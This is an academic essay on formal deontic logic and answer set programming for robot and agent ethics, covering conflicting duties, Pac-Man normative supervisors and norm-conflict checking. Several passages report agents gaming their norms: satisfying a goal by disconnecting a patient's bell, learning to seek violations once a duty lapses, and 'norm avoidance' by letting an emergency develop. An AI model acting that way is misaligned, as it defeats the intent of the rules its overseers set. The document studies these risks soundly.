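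### Closing the facts and closing the norms

Rule 2 treats unproved facts as false, so an allergy that is not on record is taken not to exist. The rule `give :- due, not forbidden` treats unproved prohibitions as false, so an action that no rule forbids is taken to be permitted. A solver handles both in the same way, but they rest on different assumptions.

Suppose a patient arrives unconscious, so nobody can ask about allergies, and the doctor prescribes a drug so new that the hospital's code has no rule about robots giving it. A robot that treats both unproved facts and unproved prohibitions as false gives the drug, because it can't prove that the patient has an allergy or that the code forbids the act. A more cautious program requires proof that the patient has no allergy (`-allergy`), that the code allows the act (`permitted`), or both.

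| Conditions for giving a dose that is due | Record blank, code silent | Tested negative, code silent | Record blank, code permits | Tested negative, code permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `not allergy, not forbidden` | gives | gives | gives | gives |
| `-allergy, not forbidden` | holds | gives | holds | gives |
| `not allergy, permitted` | holds | holds | gives | gives |
| `-allergy, permitted` | holds | holds | holds | gives |

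Treating unrecorded facts as false is reasonable when someone has committed to recording every positive case. An airline does this for its flights, but a blank allergy field may mean only that nobody asked. The rule `-allergy :- asked, not allergy` is a good compromise because it concludes that a patient has no allergy only if someone asked and no allergy was recorded. It still depends on the patient knowing the answer and on staff entering it.

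Tests can supply missing facts, but they can't reveal what a code requires in cases it doesn't cover, so somebody with authority has to make a rule. A programmer who writes `not forbidden` makes a rule on the hospital's behalf that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. The program also relies on the code being complete, meaning that it contains every prohibition the hospital would want. If "forbidden" means morally wrong, the assumption is much stronger, because everything wrong that the robot could do must already follow from what the programmers wrote.

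Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, describe a new neighbour who plans to build a fence if it is permitted. A cautious neighbour waits for explicit permission, while an adventurous one concludes that building is allowed unless there is a known prohibition, and withdraws that conclusion on learning of one. Cabalar (2022), in *Deontic ASP*, draws the same contrast for parking. But withdrawing a conclusion does not undo actions already based on it, such as building the fence or, for a robot, giving an injection before learning of an allergy.

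Caution can also cause harm, as when the most cautious program in the table withholds an urgent drug from the unconscious patient because it lacks a proof. Any program that has to act will treat some missing proof as decisive, so the programmer chooses which mistakes are more likely. When there is time, the program can ask first, using a rule that combines the two negations. The rule `ask :- due, not allergy, not -allergy` applies only when the program has no evidence either way, and a similar rule can refer an act to a person when the code doesn't cover it. Engesser and Ciabattoni's rule for a car that cannot rule out a cyclist is similar, and in ASP its condition would be `not -cyclist`. However, default negation expresses only the program's own lack of evidence. To reason about what a nurse doesn't know, a robot would need a logic of belief, and Engesser and Ciabattoni note that nobody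 had combined one with such programs.

In one respect, "not forbidden" is more reliable here than in the double-effect checker, where it could mean that the search had run out of time. For finite programs of the kind Cabalar and colleagues use, a complete search always ends. It may still take a long time, since they show that deciding whether such a program has an answer set is NP-complete even when no rule has "or" in its conclusion.

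### Moral cases by abduction and counterfactuals

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used logic programs to model trolley cases. Their programs rely on abduction, which means looking for assumptions that would make a given conclusion true. The programmer lists possible decisions, such as throwing the switch or doing nothing, as assumptions, and the program derives the consequences of each. Constraints then remove the decisions that break a moral rule, and preferences rank those that remain.

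Berreby and colleagues complained that the programmer had to label each killing as intentional or not. Pereira and Saptawijaya also developed a method that uses a counterfactual question to tell a means from a side effect. For the man on the footbridge, the question is whether the five would have survived if the trolley had not hit him. The program answers it in three steps:

1. It uses abduction to explain what happened: somebody pushed the man.
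2. It makes "the trolley hits the man" false and keeps the other background conditions fixed.
3. It works out what follows. No rule now makes the trolley stop, so by default it doesn't stop, and the five die.

The collision is therefore a means of saving the five, so the doctrine of double effect forbids the push. In the switch case, the five would survive even if the trolley hit nobody on the side track, so the death there is a side effect.

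This test is a clear improvement on a label, but its last step assumes that the program lists every way the trolley could stop. Suppose an emergency brake would have stopped it a moment later. The collision counts as a means if the program leaves out the brake. If the brake is included, the five would have survived without the collision, so it no longer counts as a means, even though it actually stopped the trolley. Billy's spare rock raises the same problem for any test of this form.

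### Obligations as goals

Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, use abduction differently and have no deontic operator in the program. Their framework has four parts: a logic program P that represents an agent's beliefs; a set of goals G; a set of candidate assumptions A, which includes the agent's possible actions; and an ordering < of the resulting models. The agent has to choose assumptions that make every goal true and result in a model with no better alternative.

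A duty that people can break becomes a goal with a worse alternative. If p is obligatory and s is the consequence of not doing p, the goal is "p or s", and the ordering ranks models with p above models with s. In their library example, the goal is that a borrower either has no overdue book or is liable to a fine. A rule that nobody can break becomes a goal with no alternative. Because the ordering is separate from the goals, a planner that runs out of time can act on the best solution it has found so far.

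For Chisholm's story, the goals are:

- Jones goes, or sanction 1 applies.
- If Jones goes, he tells his neighbours, or sanction 2 applies.
- If Jones does not go, he does not tell them, or sanction 3 applies.

Models with fewer sanctions are better, so in the best one Jones goes and tells his neighbours. To represent that he does not go, Kowalski and Satoh remove "go" from the candidate assumptions. The best remaining model contains only sanction 1, which records the breach of his original duty. Jones should now say nothing, since telling his neighbours would add sanction 3.

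Kowalski and Satoh's definition of "ought" works less well. O(p) follows when p is true in all the best models. If Jones cannot go in any available model, it follows that he ought not to go. Likewise, if Smith has been robbed, it follows that he ought to be robbed. The definition makes every fact in the program obligatory, which is half of the result that discredited Mally's 1926 system, where p and O(p) were equivalent. Kowalski and Satoh admit that the conclusion about Smith is unintuitive, but reply that an agent should attend to satisfying its goals and not to which oughts follow from them. This reply is fair if the program is used only for planning, but not if an overseer reads its output as a list of the robot's duties.

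The ways of satisfying a goal also need careful ranking. An agent can satisfy "if a patient rings, answer within a minute" by answering, or by disconnecting the bell so that no patient can ring. Kowalski and Satoh recognise that agents can satisfy conditional goals by prevention, and they leave the choice to the ordering, so somebody has to rank answering the bell above disconnecting it.

The framework applies the closed-world assumption to both facts and norms. Anything missing from a model is false in it, and p is permitted whenever O(¬p) does not follow. To permit something explicitly, the designer writes a goal that rules out the sanction, for example that an authorised vehicle in the park is not liable to a fine.

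### Keeping the duty and the facts apart

Cabalar and colleagues add duties to ASP as separate statements. For each basic sentence p, their deontic equilibrium logic has the symbols p, O(p) and F(p), each of which can be true, explicitly false or unknown. Permission for p is strong if F(p) is explicitly false, meaning that the code expressly permits p, and weak if F(p) is merely unproved.

The designer then needs an explicit rule to close the norms. The rule "if F(p) is unproved, p is permitted" permits acts by default, and "if permission for p is unproved, p is forbidden" forbids them by default. The designer chooses which acts each rule covers. A hospital could by default permit new delivery routes and forbid new drugs, which is much better than one policy for everything.

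The logic also weakens axiom D. It rejects an answer set that contains both O(p) and F(p) only if the set has no information about whether p is true. Suppose an inland cottage has a fence. Fences are forbidden, but if there is one it must be white, and a white fence is a fence. The answer set then contains both F(fence) and O(fence). The logic accepts this because the fence is already there, in violation of the ban. A further rule can impose a fine when both F(fence) and "fence" hold. If a logic withdrew the ban once it was broken, the fine would disappear too, which logicians call the drowning problem.

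Conditional duties combine the two kinds of detachment. O(q|p) is short for two rules:

- q is obligatory if p is true.
- q is obligatory if p is obligatory and there is no evidence that p is false.

These rules give Jones a duty to tell his neighbours he is coming as long as nothing shows that he is staying at home. Adding the fact that he does not go blocks that duty and produces a ban on telling them. O(go) remains, so the answer set records a broken duty. The solution is neat, but it makes the duty to tell depend on evidence. If Jones is at home but the program lacks that fact, it still derives a duty to announce his visit.

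The logic can ultimately apply O and F only to basic sentences, so it turns "the robot ought to use the lift or the stairs" into "the robot ought to use the lift, or it ought to use the stairs". A solver returns an answer set for each duty, and in one of them a robot that takes the stairs has broken a duty to use the lift. Cabalar and colleagues accept this loss of expressive power in exchange for programs that ordinary solvers can run.

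Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* presents a working solver for the logic. The solver sorts its conclusions into facts, obligations and prohibitions, and can explain them in sentences that the programmer supplies. For example, it reports that a fence is permitted because the cottage is by the sea. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) adds reasoning about time.

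### Duties as constraints

Gopal Gupta and colleagues take a more radical approach in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*. They use no symbol for "ought" at all. Norms become constraints that reject unacceptable answer sets:

| Norm | Constraint | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | `:- not p.` | answer sets without proof of p |
| p is forbidden | `:- not -p.` | answer sets without proof that p is false |
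| p is permitted | `:- -p.` | answer sets with proof that p is false |

Constraints have the advantage that they can reject answer sets but cannot add facts to them. Gupta and colleagues warn against expressing Jones's duty as `go :- not -go`, because the program would then conclude that Jones went whenever it had no information about whether he did.

The last row of the table contains a mistake, however. Suppose a robot may use the lift but takes the stairs, and its log contains `-lift`. The constraint for the permission then rejects the answer set, so not using the lift counts as a violation even though the robot was only permitted to use it.

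The program for Chisholm's story has four lines. The solver may freely assume either that Jones goes or that he doesn't, and either that he tells his neighbours or that he doesn't.

1. `-go :- not go, not -go.` Jones ought to go.
2. `:- go, not tell.` If he goes, he ought to tell them.
3. `:- -go, not -tell.` If he does not go, he ought not to tell them.
4. `-go.` Jones does not go.

The constraint `:- not go` would be simpler than line 1, but it would leave no answer set once Jones stays at home. Gupta and colleagues therefore use a rule that excludes only answer sets containing neither `go` nor `-go`. If both were missing, line 1 would derive `-go`, which would make the rule's own condition false.

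With line 4 in place, lines 1 and 2 have no effect, and line 3 requires `-tell`. The only answer set is {-go, -tell}, in which Jones does not go and does not tell anyone that he is coming. There is no contradiction, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that this approach resolves the paradox "elegantly".

### Does this resolve the paradox?

Without line 4, the program has two answer sets, {go, tell} and {-go, -tell}, and does not rank them. Line 1 rules out only answer sets that contain neither `go` nor `-go`. Gupta and colleagues write a ban on killing as `kill :- not -kill, not kill`. A ban on going would therefore be `go :- not -go, not go`, which rules out the same sets, so a duty to go and a duty to stay at home have the same effect in this program.

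Once Jones stays at home, his duty to go disappears from the result. Gupta and colleagues intend this, and say that people too would drop an obligation after a violation. But Cabalar and colleagues report a consensus among deontic logicians that violating an obligation does not defeat it, and Hatschka and colleagues warn that treating a duty after a breach as an exception partly loses the original duty. The program treats a violation as an exception, which leads to the drowning problem, where the violated duty disappears. In a hospital, no incident report would follow because the program would not show that a duty had been broken.

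The program also gives the two conditionals in Chisholm's story the same encoding. "It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them" and "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them" both become `:- go, not tell`. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the sentences differ because one evaluates "Jones goes" in an ideal world for the first and in the actual world for the second. That is correct in SDL, but the constraint checks a single answer set, so it cannot express the difference. The program also derives neither of the duties that conflict in SDL, so it avoids the puzzle partly by leaving them out.

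Comparing the four things Jones could do shows how much is missing. The right-hand column applies Cabalar and colleagues' rules for conditional duties to the same story.

| What Jones does | Lines 1–3 as constraints | Deontic equilibrium logic |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells them | acceptable | no violation |
| Goes without telling them | no answer set | breaks the duty to tell |
| Stays and does not tell them | acceptable | breaks the duty to go |
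| Stays but tells them he is coming | no answer set | breaks the duty to go and the ban on telling |

The constraints treat full compliance and a broken promise alike, and they cannot describe the other two cases. The same problem arises in Forrester's gentle murder, where Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is "not possible for Smith to kill, without killing gently". A monitor that used this program on a violent killing would report that the facts were inconsistent.

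The use of constraints can reasonably be defended, because a planner needs to find acceptable courses of action and constraints are a quick way to reject the others. Gupta and colleagues also have a version that records a violation with the symbol `ignore_obligation`, which becomes true when Jones stays at home. With this symbol, a duty to go and a ban on going are no longer equivalent, because the symbol becomes true when he stays under the duty and when he goes under the ban.

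Their longest example uses such symbols well. John has borrowed a car and ought to return it, by noon and with its battery charged. If somebody wrecks the car, `fail_to_return_car` becomes true, and so do the symbols for missing the deadline and for not returning the car charged. Another rule could use these symbols to require compensation. The conditions that suspend John's duties are also sensible, such as illness or a wrecked car, whereas Jones's duty to go is suspended simply because he does not go.

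The constraint approach can therefore record violations if the programmer encodes them. But `fail_to_return_car` is very close to the violation symbols of Meyer and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no notion of violation. The constraint approach also still needs a reason to prefer answer sets without such symbols. Kowalski and Satoh provide one with their ordering, and Hatschka and colleagues do so with weak constraints, which attach a penalty to each violation.

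### Who has to prove what

The constraint `:- not give` demands proof that the robot gave the dose. If the robot gives it but the scanner fails to record this, the constraint treats the duty as unfulfilled. Cabalar and Moar's solver has separate operators for the possible states of the evidence:

| Status of a duty to give the dose | Condition |
|---|---|
| Violated | there is proof that the robot did not give it |
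| Not fulfilled | there is no proof that the robot gave it |
| Undetermined | there is no proof either way |

A programmer can have the monitor count every duty in the second row as violated, which presumes guilt, or report only proven violations, which presumes innocence. Logic gives no reason to prefer either policy, so a programmer who types `not give` instead of `-give` has settled a moral question about the burden of proof, perhaps without noticing.

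The right choice can also differ within one program. If there is no record of a dose, it is sensible to assume that the patient may not have had it and send a nurse to check, but it would be unfair to assume the same thing when deciding whom to blame. A robot that concluded from the missing record that no dose had been given, and supplied another, could give the patient twice the prescribed amount.

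## Handling conflicting obligations

A program can prove that it has two duties that cannot both be fulfilled, which leaves it with no acceptable action. The standard example is Plato's dilemma, in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take a child to hospital. (The name comes from a passage in the *Republic* about returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad.) Almost everyone agrees that the parent should go to the hospital. Formal methods differ in whether they produce this answer and in what happens to the promise.

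### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

SDL can't describe the case. Let *meet* stand for "the parent meets the friend" and *help* for "the parent takes the child to hospital".

1. O(meet) holds because of the promise.
2. O(help) holds because of the emergency.
3. help → ¬meet holds because the parent cannot be in two places at once.
4. O(¬meet) follows from lines 2 and 3 by the inheritance rule.
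5. ¬O(¬meet) follows from line 1 by axiom D, and contradicts line 4.

Line 3 is not a truth of logic, so the designer has to add it as something that holds in every world of the model.

Deleting axiom D removes the contradiction in line 5, but the rest of SDL still combines O(p) and O(q) into O(p ∧ q). This is because p → (q → (p ∧ q)) is a theorem, so necessitation and two uses of axiom K give the combined duty. Let *burn* stand for "the parent burns the restaurant down". The derivation then continues from line 4:

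- O(meet ∧ ¬meet) follows from lines 1 and 4.
- (meet ∧ ¬meet) → burn is a theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction.
- O(burn) follows by the inheritance rule.

Any other sentence could replace "burn", so a single conflict makes everything obligatory, which logicians call deontic explosion. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) lists three requirements that Lou Goble set for a logic that tolerates conflicts. It must treat two conflicting duties as consistent, not let them make everything obligatory, and explain why certain familiar arguments about duties seem valid. The third requirement is the hard one, because a logic can avoid the explosion just by giving up enough inferences.

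### Keeping both duties

Suppose a parent ought to meet a friend and ought to help a child, but cannot do both. The simplest solution is to drop the rule that combines separate duties, so that the parent has each duty but no duty to do both. This gives the parent no guidance, and it also blocks good arguments. If the parent ought to phone or text the friend, and ought not to phone because the hospital ward forbids calls, then surely the parent ought to text, but proving this requires combining the two duties.

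A natural compromise is to combine duties only when someone can fulfil both. Yet if the inheritance rule remains, the explosion returns by a route that starts with Ross's paradox:

1. O(meet) implies O(meet ∨ burn), by the inheritance rule.
2. O(¬meet) holds because the parent ought to help the child.
3. The parent can fulfil both of these duties, by burning the restaurant down and not meeting the friend. They therefore combine into O((meet ∨ burn) ∧ ¬meet).
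4. O(burn) follows by the inheritance rule.

To avoid this, Goble restricts the inheritance rule as well, so that a duty passes to its consequences only if fulfilling it is permitted. Line 1 then fails, because O(¬meet) means that meeting the friend is not permitted.

Another approach is to use paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) develops logics with two kinds of negation. In one of them, a duty to do something and a duty not to do it can coexist if "not" is the weaker negation. With ordinary negation, the conflict still implies everything, so this logic can represent minor dilemmas but not the one in *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother in a concentration camp must choose which of her children will live. This is a serious limitation because the worst dilemmas are the main reason for wanting such a logic.

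Bas van Fraassen proposed a more successful approach in 1973, which John Horty later connected with default logic, a formal theory of conclusions that new information can overturn. The idea is to reason from maximal consistent subsets, which are sets of norms that someone can obey together and that would no longer have this property if they included any further norm. Suppose the parent also ought to feed the cat and has time to do so either way. There are two such subsets, {meet, feed} and {help, feed}. As in input/output logic, one can then define duties in two ways:

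- A duty is whatever follows from at least one subset. The parent ought to meet the friend, ought to help the child and ought to feed the cat.
- A duty is whatever follows from every subset. The parent ought to feed the cat, and ought to meet the friend or help the child.

Neither definition leads to explosion, because neither combines conclusions from different subsets. The argument about texting also works, since "phone or text" and "don't phone" belong to the same subset.

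But both definitions give the dinner and the emergency equal weight, so someone has to rank the duties to get the right verdict. Under the second definition, a parent who goes to dinner has fulfilled every duty. Hatschka and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier programming language for agents, which satisfied a maximal subset of obligations without considering which mattered more.

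### Rules that can lose

Defeasible deontic logic adds a ranking to the rules, called a superiority relation, that specifies which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes two other kinds of rule that the logic uses alongside defeasible ones: strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeaters, which can block a conclusion but not establish one.

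For Plato's dilemma, a designer could write two defeasible rules:

- r1: if there is a promise, the parent ought to meet the friend.
- r2: if there is an emergency, the parent ought to help the child.

The designer also states that the two acts exclude each other and that r2 is superior to r1. To prove a duty, the prover needs an applicable rule for it, and a stronger rule must override every applicable rule against it. It can therefore prove O(help), since r2 is superior to r1, but not O(meet), since no rule is superior to r2. If r2 were only a defeater, it would release the parent from the dinner without creating a duty to go to the hospital. Defeaters are useful for permissions, such as the traffic rule that lets drivers turn right at a red light when it is safe.

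If the designer forgets to rank r1 and r2, each rule blocks the other and the prover derives neither duty. The parent may then go to dinner, go to the hospital or stay at home. SDL has the opposite problem of deriving too many duties from an unranked conflict.

Hatschka and colleagues instead use answer set programming with *weak constraints*, which penalise an answer set rather than reject it. With hard constraints, which *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* uses for obligations, a duty to meet and a conflicting duty to help would leave the program with no answer set. Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. In their encoding of Plato's dilemma, leaving out the duty to help adds a penalty of one point at level 3, and leaving out the duty to meet adds one point at level 2.

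| Solution | Penalty at level 3 | Penalty at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to help; the parent goes to the hospital | 0 | 1 |
| Duty to meet; the parent goes to dinner | 1 | 0 |
| Neither duty | 1 | 1 |

The first solution wins, and it would still win if the parent had to break a hundred dinner promises. If the number of broken duties should matter, the designer can put duties on the same level and give them weights. For example, three duties of weight 1 together balance one duty of weight 3.

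Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all obligations comparable and that some codes may need solutions that cannot be compared. This can cause errors when their procedure assigns levels to duties. The procedure starts from a list of comparisons, such as "helping the child matters more than dinner", and gives the lowest level to every duty that does not outrank another. A duty that nobody has compared with anything therefore gets the lowest level too. If the designer forgets to compare "do not leave the baby alone at home" with the other duties, that duty gets the same level as dinner.

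### One order for everything

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, propose that explicit ethical rules should guide an AI system throughout its training as well as when it acts. Their demonstration program, written in C, ranks ethical properties and compares actions from the top down. It selects the action that breaks fewer rules at the first level where the two differ. In their sample ranking, protection of life has priority 100, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and commitments 30. These numbers only give an order, so 100 does not mean "twice as important as 50". In one example, a parent must choose between going to dinner, which breaks the rule on protecting life, and going to the hospital, which breaks the rule on commitments. Protection of life ranks higher, so the parent should go to the hospital.

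The order already implies that promises may be broken in an emergency, so nobody has to write that exception separately. The program's explanation also still lists the broken commitment as a violation, which is a clear advantage over a proof that omits it. Drechsler and Plump concede that a total order may be too rigid.

A more specific weakness of the published comparison is that it records only whether an action breaks a rule. Suppose a rescue robot must choose between a route that endangers one bystander and requires a lie, and a route that endangers fifty people but requires no lie. Each route breaks the rule on protecting life once, so the program treats them as equal on that rule and moves to the next rule on its list. If they also tie on every rule before the one against lying, the robot takes the route that endangers fifty people because it avoids the lie. A designer could fix this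 by counting people instead of rules, but would then have to decide how the size of a harm should affect the comparison.

Some rules are "hard", meaning they come before all others. The sample ranking makes non-discrimination hard but not protection of life, so the program would let someone die if the only way to save them involved a discriminatory choice. Drechsler and Plump say their ranking is only an illustration, but it shows how labelling a rule "hard", which sounds like a safeguard, can reverse a priority.

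### Learning the balance from cases

People often find it easier to judge a case than to rank duties in general. GenEth, a program that the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson presented in 2014, relies on this. For each training case, ethicists score how far each of two actions satisfies or violates certain duties, and say which action is right. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's and looks for a principle that fits all the verdicts. It learns thresholds, not weights, so one action is preferable if its advantages on certain duties are large enough and its disadvantages small enough.

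Suppose the scores run from −2 to +2 and the ethicists supply two cases:

| Case | Right action | Its advantage in preventing harm | Its advantage in keeping promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical emergency or dinner | Hospital | +4 | −2 |
| Scraped knee or conducting a friend's wedding | Wedding | −1 | +4 |

The principle "prefer an action that is at least 3 points better on either duty" fits both. Suppose the child has a medical emergency on the day of the wedding. Going to the hospital is 4 points better at preventing harm and attending the wedding is 4 points better at keeping promises, so each action is preferable to the other under the principle. The ethicists would have to judge this case too, and the program would have to revise the principle.

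The method helps because a designer doesn't have to invent a complete ranking in advance, but the ethicists still choose the duties and the scores. The Andersons sensibly rely on cases where ethicists agree, but this means the program has to extrapolate in the cases where people disagree.

### The Pac-Man experiments

The best-known tests of such methods use the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 97 food pellets and wins by eating all of them before either of two ghosts catches it. Eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. Researchers add norms that forbid this. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghost, and a "vegetarian" one may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one.

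*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic that supervises a program already trained to play Pac-Man. At each move, the supervisor removes the forbidden actions and the program chooses the best of the rest. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor chooses a "lesser evil" by counting the norms that each action would apply and subtracting those it would defeat. In a batch of 100 games, a "vegan" Pac-Man, forbidden to eat ghosts, ate none and won 92% of the time.

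*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests with 250 training games and 1,000 test games. Hatschka and colleagues then used the same numbers of games to test a supervisor based on weak constraints. The table combines the results of both papers, and its running times come from Hatschka and colleagues.

| Norms | Method | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game | Average time |
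|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 | – |
| Vegan | Defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | Weak constraints | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Defeasible logic | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | Weak constraints | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | Weak constraints | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 / 0.043 | 6.7 s |

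Both supervisors nearly eliminated the forbidden behaviour without reducing the number of wins. The weak constraints were faster, but the other differences between the methods are small enough to be due to chance. In 1,000 vegan games, for example, the totals were 31 and 43 ghosts eaten. Defeasible logic won 89.3% of the games in the vegetarian batch of 1,000. Hatschka and colleagues list 94%, which would make it look clearly better, but that figure matches the earlier batch of 100 games.

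These experiments provide little evidence about conflicts between duties, because the vegan code has only one norm. Neufeld and colleagues said in 2021 that the code needed no mechanism for resolving conflicts. Pac-Man violates the norm when no available move complies with it. They proved that this happens in just two situations, when Pac-Man is caught between two scared ghosts or when a ghost has cornered it in a dead end.

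The "weak vegan" code of Hatschka and colleagues is a better test. Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating either. The first norm has the highest priority. In 1,000 games Pac-Man ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, which is what the ranking should produce. But even here the designers chose the ranking, and the test shows only that the solver followed it.

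Neufeld and colleagues tried to prevent Pac-Man from eating ghosts by keeping it away from the power pellets. When they had it avoid the pellets, it ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. When they closed off whole regions around the pellets, it won none, because those regions also contained food it needed.

In another variant, once Pac-Man had broken the vegan norm, it could eat any number of ghosts for the rest of the game. It broke the norm in 55 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards taught the player to get into situations where it had to eat a ghost. The evidence is weak, because 55 violations is not far above the 43 ghosts eaten under the ordinary vegan code. But it is reasonable to worry that a learner may gain more reward by violating a duty if the duty then disappears.

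### Learning with ranked norms

A supervisor that only filters moves cannot plan ahead. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan instead built the norms into the training in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025). Their method penalises the learner whenever it violates a norm. It doesn't reward compliance, because a learner could then prolong a task to collect more rewards. Each norm is a separate objective, and an algorithm calculates penalties large enough to enforce the designer's ranking of the norms. They prove that a policy can minimise the violations of every norm at once if, in every state, some action is best for all the norms. Dilemmas break this condition, and the ranking then determines which norms take priority.

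*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extends the method to neural networks and criticises strict rankings. If every course of action carries some risk of breaking the top norm, a strict ranking makes the agent minimise that risk and ignore everything else. A parent who ranked their child's safety first in this way would never go out to dinner, because leaving the house slightly increases the danger to the child. The paper instead uses a "fuzzy" preference, under which a large improvement on a lower norm can justify a very small loss on a higher one. This is closer to how most people live, but it requires someone to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

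*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) identifies another danger, "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms. Exceptions make this possible. If an emergency cancels a robot's promise, a robot that would rather not keep it has a reason to let an emergency develop.

### Finding conflicts before deployment

Designers can also look for conflicts in a code before any machine uses it. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, are meant for this. As *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, each rule has a default response, which may have "hedge clauses" that replace it under certain conditions. Plato's dilemma could begin as two rules:

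- When DinnerTime then MeetFriend within 30 minutes.
- When ChildInjured then GoToHospital within 30 minutes.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks such rules for five faults, two of which are conflicts. A rule has a *vacuous* conflict if triggering it always leads to a violation, and a *situational* one if this happens only in some situations. The dinner rule has a situational conflict, since it causes no trouble when the child is well. The other three faults are redundant rules, rules that prevent desirable behaviour and rules that still allow undesirable behaviour. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends fixing conflicts first, because they can distort the other checks. For example, a rule can seem redundant only because triggering it also triggers a conflict elsewhere.

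*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) combines this tool, which examines the whole set of rules, with a method that compares rules in pairs. Comparing only pairs can miss a conflict. For example, if the parent has promised to attend three events and has time for any two but not all three, each pair of promises is consistent but the whole set is not.

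*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example of a conflict the checks can find. A system is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect that no longer allows this. The system must stop tracking to respect the patient's consent, but must continue tracking to monitor the patient's health. The tool identified the two rules responsible.

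Once a designer knows about a conflict, a hedge clause can settle it, as in "when DinnerTime then MeetFriend, unless ChildInjured, then CallFriend". This is more flexible than Formal Raising's single order, because the designer can consider each situation separately and include what the parent owes the friend. It is also more work, since the eight properties in Formal Raising's sample ranking form 28 pairs, and each pair might need its own clause. Checking for conflicts before deployment is valuable with either method, but the check can't find a conflict that the model leaves out. If the model omits the fact that the parent can't be at the restaurant and the hospital at once, the two rules will look consistent.

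### Who may do the ranking

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a "dutiful" agent that helps other people only if it can still complete its assigned task. In the paper's simulated rescue missions, a user tells the agent to save John, and on the way it notices another victim, Sheila. The dutiful agent saves John first. This rule is sensible when a life is at stake on both sides, but if the assigned task is to meet the friend for dinner, the same rule would have the parent go to dinner rather than help the child.

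The "utilitarian" agent turns aside for Sheila, and John dies. This looks like a clash between welfare and promises, but the agent's calculation is also short-sighted, because it evaluates only the moment when Sheila is on board, before John dies. Picking up a victim adds 50 points and a death subtracts 100, so the agent would not have turned aside if it had counted John's death.

No logic can determine who has the right to decide that lives matter more than promises, or that assigned tasks matter more than strangers. Drechsler and Plump leave the ranking of these obligations to the institution that uses the system, which makes the choice visible but does not justify it to everyone affected. The Jiminy architecture, on which Alcaraz builds, uses arguments from several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. This is fairer than letting a programmer decide alone,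 but someone still has to choose the stakeholders and decide how to settle their disagreements.

Another option is to refer conflicts to a human. In Formal Raising, this can happen when two actions break the same number of rules at every level. If the parent has promised the same evening to two friends, the program reports a tie, and a person may then decide. But the program never refers a conflict that the ranking settles, even if people dispute the ranking. Referral also takes time, and the child gets no help while the robot waits for an answer. The designer therefore has to choose what the robot does in the meantime, which means ranking the obligations anyway.

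When a promise conflicts with another obligation, the best person to ask is often the one who received the promise. If a parent has made a promise to a friend and an emergency conflicts with it, a supervisor or an ethics committee can only judge that the emergency matters more, but the friend can release the parent from the promise, which removes the conflict.

### What the parent still owes

Suppose the parent cannot reach the friend and goes straight to the hospital. The parent has done the right thing, but surely owes the friend an explanation and probably an apology. Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that when two oughts conflict, acting on one does not eliminate the other, and that the regret people feel afterwards reflects this. Philosophers call what remains a moral residue. Ruth Barcan Marcus and others used it to argue that dilemmas are real:

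1. It is appropriate for the parent to feel guilty about the dinner and to apologise.
2. This is appropriate only if the parent has failed to do something that they ought to have done.
3. So the parent still had a duty to meet the friend.

If this is correct, axiom D is false, and so is any method that removes the losing duty.

The usual reply rejects the second step. W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter paradox) held in 1930 that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty, a real moral consideration that a stronger one can outweigh. People who rightly break a promise should feel compunction but not repentance, and they have a further duty to make it up to the other person. On this view, the parent apologizes because of that further duty, and the apology does not show that the parent did wrong. Feelings are also an unreliable guide, since a driver who hits a child through no fault of their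 own may feel terrible guilt.

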